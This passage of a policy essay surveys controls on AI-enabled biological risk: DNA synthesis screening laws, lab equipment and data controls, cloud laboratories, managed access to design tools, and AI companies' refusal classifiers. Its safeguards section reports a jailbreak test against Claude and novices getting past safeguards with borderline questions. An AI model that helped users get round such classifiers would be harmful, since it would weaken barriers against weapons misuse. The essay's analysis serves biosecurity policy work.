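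The United States and China matter most for general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review, they control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI and, by one count, all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models. An agreement between the two governments could therefore affect more of the leading models than an Australia Group entry adopted by all 42 member states. Biological tools come from more countries. The United States and China produce most of them, but Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also contribute, and a small laboratory elsewhere could build an important one.

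The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in September 2026, and the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither country is publicly known to have agreed to limit the release of model weights. China has strong reasons to resist a general limit, because open models have won its companies users around the world. To enforce a limit, it would also have to supervise many developers. As early as November 2025, CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies building some of the best open-weight models, so an informal promise from one of them would achieve little.

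A narrower agreement is more realistic. A pandemic would threaten China as much as anyone, and the AI safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks. Each government could require its own developers to test their most capable models for such help before publishing the weights, and to delay release if the results were bad. At first, neither government would have to let the other inspect its companies' models, so each would have to trust the other's testing. Ordinary models could remain free to download. The agreement would have to come soon, because it would not affect weights that people had already copied.

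## Which materials, machines, services and data can still be restricted?

A person who has downloaded an open model still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work to make a weapon with its help. Anyone who wants to build a better tool needs data to train it and computers to run it. Governments can restrict some of these things even when they cannot restrict the model itself.

AI has done least to weaken the controls on nuclear material and chemical ingredients. Biology is different because a laboratory can order custom DNA online, so most of the newer proposals focus on it. Restricting computing power is a poor way to control biological design tools, since most need far less than the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

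### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA turn digital genetic sequences into physical samples. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes them as one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and actual biological capability. The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, but this does little to weaken the chokepoint because someone who copies a sequence still lacks a physical sample.

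Suppose a university biologist developing a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches nothing, the supplier normally confirms that the customer belongs to a real institution and makes the DNA. This gene does match, so an employee looks into who she is, where she works and what she wants it for. Carter and Butchello (2026) report in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that suppliers often ask at this point for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order.

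The databases are the weak part of DNA screening. Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing sequences works when a threat resembles something already known, but becomes less reliable as AI produces sequences unlike anything in nature. Two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, so a new design could be dangerous without closely resembling any entry in the database. Researchers have found gaps in existing screening, and software developers have closed only some of them.

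Suppliers could instead screen sequences by what they do. The US government's 2024 screening framework called for a move in this direction by 13 October 2026. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, suppliers were to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated agent. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the new standard. Suppliers were also preparing for a deadline in a framework that President Trump had told agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace.

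Screening by function is also hard, because biologists often can't tell from a sequence what it does, and harmless organisms have many genes that resemble the ones pathogens rely on. If the software flags all of these, staff will spend their time on legitimate orders, but flagging only the clear cases will add little to the old databases. Suppliers will probably have to combine function screening with database matching, and rely on what they know about the customer when the results are unclear.

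### Which screening rules are binding

American policy on screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from federal guidance in 2010, through an industry standard updated in 2017, to funding conditions under President Biden. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, those conditions required anyone who took federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework.

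The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system than the old framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Federally funded scientists must now buy from certified suppliers, which have to check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers must also screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the official list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them, and it will send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them.

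The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research, and one scientist's violation can count against her whole institution. But the screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration could revise it. NIST's part also depends on funding from Congress.

Private buyers are the main omission. A company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack says that a supplier that skips it may win orders over one that screens. Part of the industry therefore wants compulsory rules. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress for them, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic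 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was by then hoping for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

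CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that California's bill on gene synthesis became law on 30 September. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analysed the May version, which barred manufacturers from making benchtop machines in California or selling them there unless they followed the 2024 federal framework. The California Senate Committee on Health's analysis of the same name (2026) adds that suppliers of synthetic DNA had the same duty, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for violations. Legislators may have changed these terms before the final vote. If they didn't, the penalty is too small to deter a company that profits from skipping checks, and the law refers to a framework that the federal government has since replaced. The law probably won't apply until 2027, because California statutes normally take effect on 1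 January unless legislators declare them urgent.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. The act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and does not appear to have become law. At the end of 2026, none of the three seems to have a rule in force that requires every supplier to screen every order.

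Export controls are narrower but already binding. The American, British and EU control lists all include genetic elements of listed pathogens, so a supplier needs a licence to send such DNA abroad. A careful exporter therefore has to recognise orders for it. But these rules don't apply to domestic sales, and because they rely on lists of known agents, they may miss new designs. In the United States, the select agent rules also cover some synthetic genetic material, whoever made it.

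### Suppliers in other countries

A buyer turned away by an American supplier can try one elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. The United States can't order foreign providers to screen, but it can make screening a condition of selling to American laboratories. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that foreign companies would comply to keep selling in the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026) also thinks market access could spread screening without a treaty, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

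This should work on suppliers that export to the United States, but it gives companies that sell only inside China or India no reason to change. ChinaTalk therefore wants Washington to bring up the screening of DNA orders in its AI talks with Beijing. This is a good argument because the burden falls on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, and neither government has much reason to want unscreened orders.

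Supplier screening has some value even when it is incomplete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder of biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that buyers can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through, so that they risk being reported to the police with each attempt.

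These are targets, and there is little public evidence of how many attackers screening has stopped or deterred. Monrad and colleagues, who fund this work, accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would move their money elsewhere if it did.

### Machines that make DNA, and machines that make data

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. Under the November policy, a federally funded laboratory may buy only machines that run only jobs authorised by a verified screener, apart from limited offline use. The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories that take no federal money. Monrad and colleagues think their plan needs these machines to be secured, but they know of nobody who works on securing them full-time.

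Export licensing is the older control on equipment. It can still work when information about the equipment is public, because someone who has read a description of a fermenter still has to obtain one. Its main weaknesses remain domestic sales and suppliers in countries outside the Australia Group.

In January 2025 BIS extended its equipment controls to instruments that could supply data for AI. It listed certain high-end flow cytometers, which measure large numbers of individual cells as they pass through a laser beam, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify and measure proteins. Drug companies and hospitals use both, and neither produces pathogens, but BIS said they can generate large amounts of detailed biological data suitable for developing AI and biological design tools. It feared that other countries would use such tools for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons.

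Controlling exports of laboratory instruments makes sense because biological AI depends heavily on good data, and an instrument is much easier to license than a dataset. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted alone, so a foreign laboratory may be able to buy a comparable instrument from a manufacturer in another country. There is no published estimate of how much data production the control has prevented.

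Restricting the instrument but not the results is also odd, because an American university can use the same spectrometer to study the same proteins and publish everything it finds, and a foreign developer can then download the data. The control makes it harder for other countries to collect their own data, which matters most for experiments that American scientists are not doing or not publishing.

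### Laboratories for hire

A novice can't easily buy laboratory robots but may be able to rent them. A cloud laboratory is an automated facility that runs experiments for customers, who send instructions and receive results over the internet. Contract research organisations provide a similar service with human staff. Both could help someone who has a design but lacks the skill to make or test it, and an AI agent could in principle write the instructions.

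Cloud laboratories are well placed to notice misuse because they see the whole experiment and the customer's payment details, whereas a DNA supplier sees only one order. They can refuse a job, stop one halfway and keep the samples, even when the underlying science is public.

American cloud laboratories, like other American laboratories, must follow the select agent rules and may not knowingly support weapons work, but no rule seems to require them as a class to vet customers or review experiments. Export law also fits their services poorly. If a customer abroad receives only a table of results, no goods have left the United States, and the results need a licence only if they amount to controlled technology.

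A reasonable rule would require these companies to verify customers, use DNA from suppliers that screen orders, keep logs, and have a biologist review unusual requests. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because growing cells and purifying proteins are routine steps in both medicine and weapons work, and a drug company may not want to explain a confidential project to the laboratory it has hired. Carter and Butchello recommend extra oversight when an AI tool is connected directly to laboratory equipment, but do not say what it should involve.

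Most of the work on this is just beginning. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio announced a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens and other biological materials. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to pass warnings to the police. Combining warnings from different suppliers would help, because a refused DNA order may mean little until the same customer asks a contract laboratory for something similar. The Australia Group's denial notices play a comparable role for exporters. As with export controls, a customer can avoid the checks by choosing a laboratory in a country that does not require them.

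### Grading new biological data by risk

If training data limit what biological AI can do, a government might restrict the most dangerous data before anyone trains a model on them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed this in *Science* in February. Its lead author, Doni Bloomfield, is one of the three lawyers who warned that export controls could hinder safety testing. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, is a co-author.

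A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 to 4 cover data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, and the restrictions increase with the danger to people. Level 4 is for experimental results on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural form.

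Researchers would need to register for level 1 data, prove their identity for level 2 and get approval for a particular use at level 3. At the top two levels they would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. The system runs the code a scientist sends, and staff check the results before she receives them. If she trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights may have to stay in the system. Health researchers in England and the United States already analyse patient records this way, though seldom on the scale that training a large AI model requires.

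Some evidence suggests that restricting data would limit what models can do. ESM3 and Evo 2 did noticeably worse on tasks involving certain viruses when their developers left data on those viruses out of training. Evo 2 improved when researchers later trained it on some data of the kind that had been left out. These experiments tested only two models on a few measures, and they don't show how much losing the data would hinder a weapons maker.

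A more serious difficulty, which the paper itself identifies, is that its grading assumes a model needs experimental data on how viruses behave before it can predict that behaviour well. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and many sequences are public. If that approach keeps improving, the restrictions would protect the wrong data. The proposal also covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already in public databases. Its value would therefore grow slowly, as results from new experiments superseded the old ones.

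Scientists have good reasons to object. Open data let others check a result, combine it with their own and respond quickly to an outbreak, and many journals and funders insist on it. The US National Institutes of Health shares human genetic data only with approved researchers, and committees can take months to decide on a request. Some decisions have seemed arbitrary to the scientists involved and are hard to appeal. Judd (2026) complains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American agencies already have incompatible rules for sharing biological data. A badly designed grading system would add another set of incompatible rules.

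Bloomfield and colleagues try to answer these complaints in the design of their proposal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write precise rules, and scientists would classify their data before starting an experiment. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The government would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, and public money would pay for a secure system that small laboratories could use. Bloomfield and colleagues told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that most biological data should remain open and only a narrow band needs protection.

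That would keep the burden light for nearly all biologists and concentrate it on virologists, some of whom do the research a country needs most in a pandemic. The scheme also has no legal force yet. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to apply it to all scientists, and if Congress delays, they want NIH to start by making it a condition of its grants. A funding condition would be easier to defend in court than a law that stopped a privately funded scientist from publishing her results, because such a law would raise the free-speech questions that the encryption cases left open.

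If data are restricted, a researcher who accepts security limits on publication may lose the exclusion for fundamental research under export law, and could then need a licence to share some of the data with a foreign student. Any system for grading data would need an agreement with BIS to prevent this, or it would burden laboratories far more than its designers intend.

Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, as the proposal acknowledges. A dataset that one laboratory posts online is available everywhere within minutes. However, the experiments at the upper levels are expensive and need rare skills, so rules in a handful of countries could cover much of this research.

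### Choosing who may use a design tool

The developer of a dangerous design tool can also control who uses it. Carter and Butchello's framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026, assigns each tool to one of four risk levels and matches the checks on users to that level. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1. A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory belongs at level 2. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and refined with new experiments belongs at level 4.

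| Risk level | Who may use a hosted version | Who may download the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Anyone | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3 (medium) | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool |
| 4 (high) | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a specific project that requires the tool |

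Hosted users face lighter checks because the developer can watch how they use the tool and cut them off. For a level 2 download, the developer might just confirm the user's email address and institution. To establish that someone has a reason to use a tool, it might hold a video call, look at identity documents and check for scientific publications. To verify a specific project, it would also ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

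Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, have used this approach for a Microsoft study of how well DNA screening detects sequences redesigned by AI tools. *Science* published the study, but the researchers did not post all of its data and tools online because some could have helped people get past screening. IBBIS helped set up tiers of access to the withheld material, and scientists with a reason to examine it could apply.

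The US advisory board had suggested a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011, but officials had no system for carrying it out. The Microsoft case shows that a leading journal will now accept such an arrangement. But that case was easy in one respect, because few people need the details and most of them work on screening. A popular design tool could have thousands of applicants.

Carter and Butchello interviewed a small international organisation with similar material, which expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to need lawyers for user agreements and export controls. A university group whose members leave every few years would struggle to keep this up. Shared platforms could take over the work, but someone would have to pay for the computers, and foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. These checks also favour people at well-known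 universities, because a capable scientist at a new institute in Ghana may have no publications and a website that nobody in Boston recognises.

Hosting can also help such a scientist by removing the need for powerful computers or the skill to install the model. For many users, a well-run hosted service would be easier to use than an open download.

Managed access currently depends on contracts and the developer's goodwill. A user licence can forbid passing the model on, but suing a user who does so will not retrieve the copies. The framework also doesn't bind a rival who publishes an equivalent tool, and over half of RAND's red-rated tools were already fully open. Under managed access, though, a model goes only to approved users who agree not to share it, so it has probably not been "published" under the EAR, and BIS could still require a licence to export it.

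### What AI companies block, and what the law requires

The companies that make the leading language models already restrict what their users can learn about biology and chemistry. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block the worrying ones. They can also close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. These measures work only while the models stay on the companies' servers.

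The companies' own tests suggest that classifiers can make a large difference. In early 2025 Anthropic reported a test of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get a version of Claude to answer forbidden questions. Classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. But these attempts were artificial, and a determined person can keep trying for weeks. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, safeguards did little to hinder most of the novices, perhaps because their questions were relevant to biosecurity but not openly about weapons. Deciding what to block is hardest for such questions.

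A stricter filter would catch more of those questions but also block more students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Companies can block fewer legitimate users by giving verified biologists fuller access, as managed access does for design tools, but they then again have to decide who is a legitimate biologist.

The laws on AI safeguards mostly require companies to explain and follow their own plans. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but the law doesn't specify which questions a model must refuse or how well a filter must work. Two more California laws,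 signed in 2026, set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors. Outside auditors could eventually tell the public whether a company's filters work as well as it claims.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among them. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations. The Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, so it can reach American and Chinese developers that the Australia Group can't.

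Both laws target very large models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 pose serious risks. Even Evo 2 falls well below both thresholds. Developers of specialised design tools can therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to test, restrict or publish a tool.

### How the controls compare

| Point of control | Does public knowledge defeat it? | Can it be enforced abroad? | What does it cost legitimate users? |
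| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA synthesis screening | No, although new designs may escape comparison with known agents | Partly, by making it a condition of selling to American laboratories | Little for most; paperwork and delays for people who work on pathogens |
| Laboratory equipment | No | Among Australia Group members for its listed items; the January 2025 instrument control is American only | Waiting for licences, and some refused sales |
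| Cloud and contract laboratories | No | Hardly at all, and few specific rules exist even in the United States | Identity checks, and some loss of confidentiality |
| New biological data | Yes for data already published; no for new results kept in a secure system | Only if other countries with advanced laboratories adopt similar rules | Nothing for most biologists; potentially a lot for virologists |
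| Managed access to design tools | Yes, once someone publishes the tool or an equivalent | A provider can refuse users anywhere, but cannot bind foreign developers | Registration for many; harder for scientists without a well-known institution |
| AI companies' safeguards | Partly, since users can look up the facts but lose the model's help | They apply to users everywhere; EU law also reaches foreign companies that serve Europe | Some blocked harmless questions, mostly in biology and chemistry |
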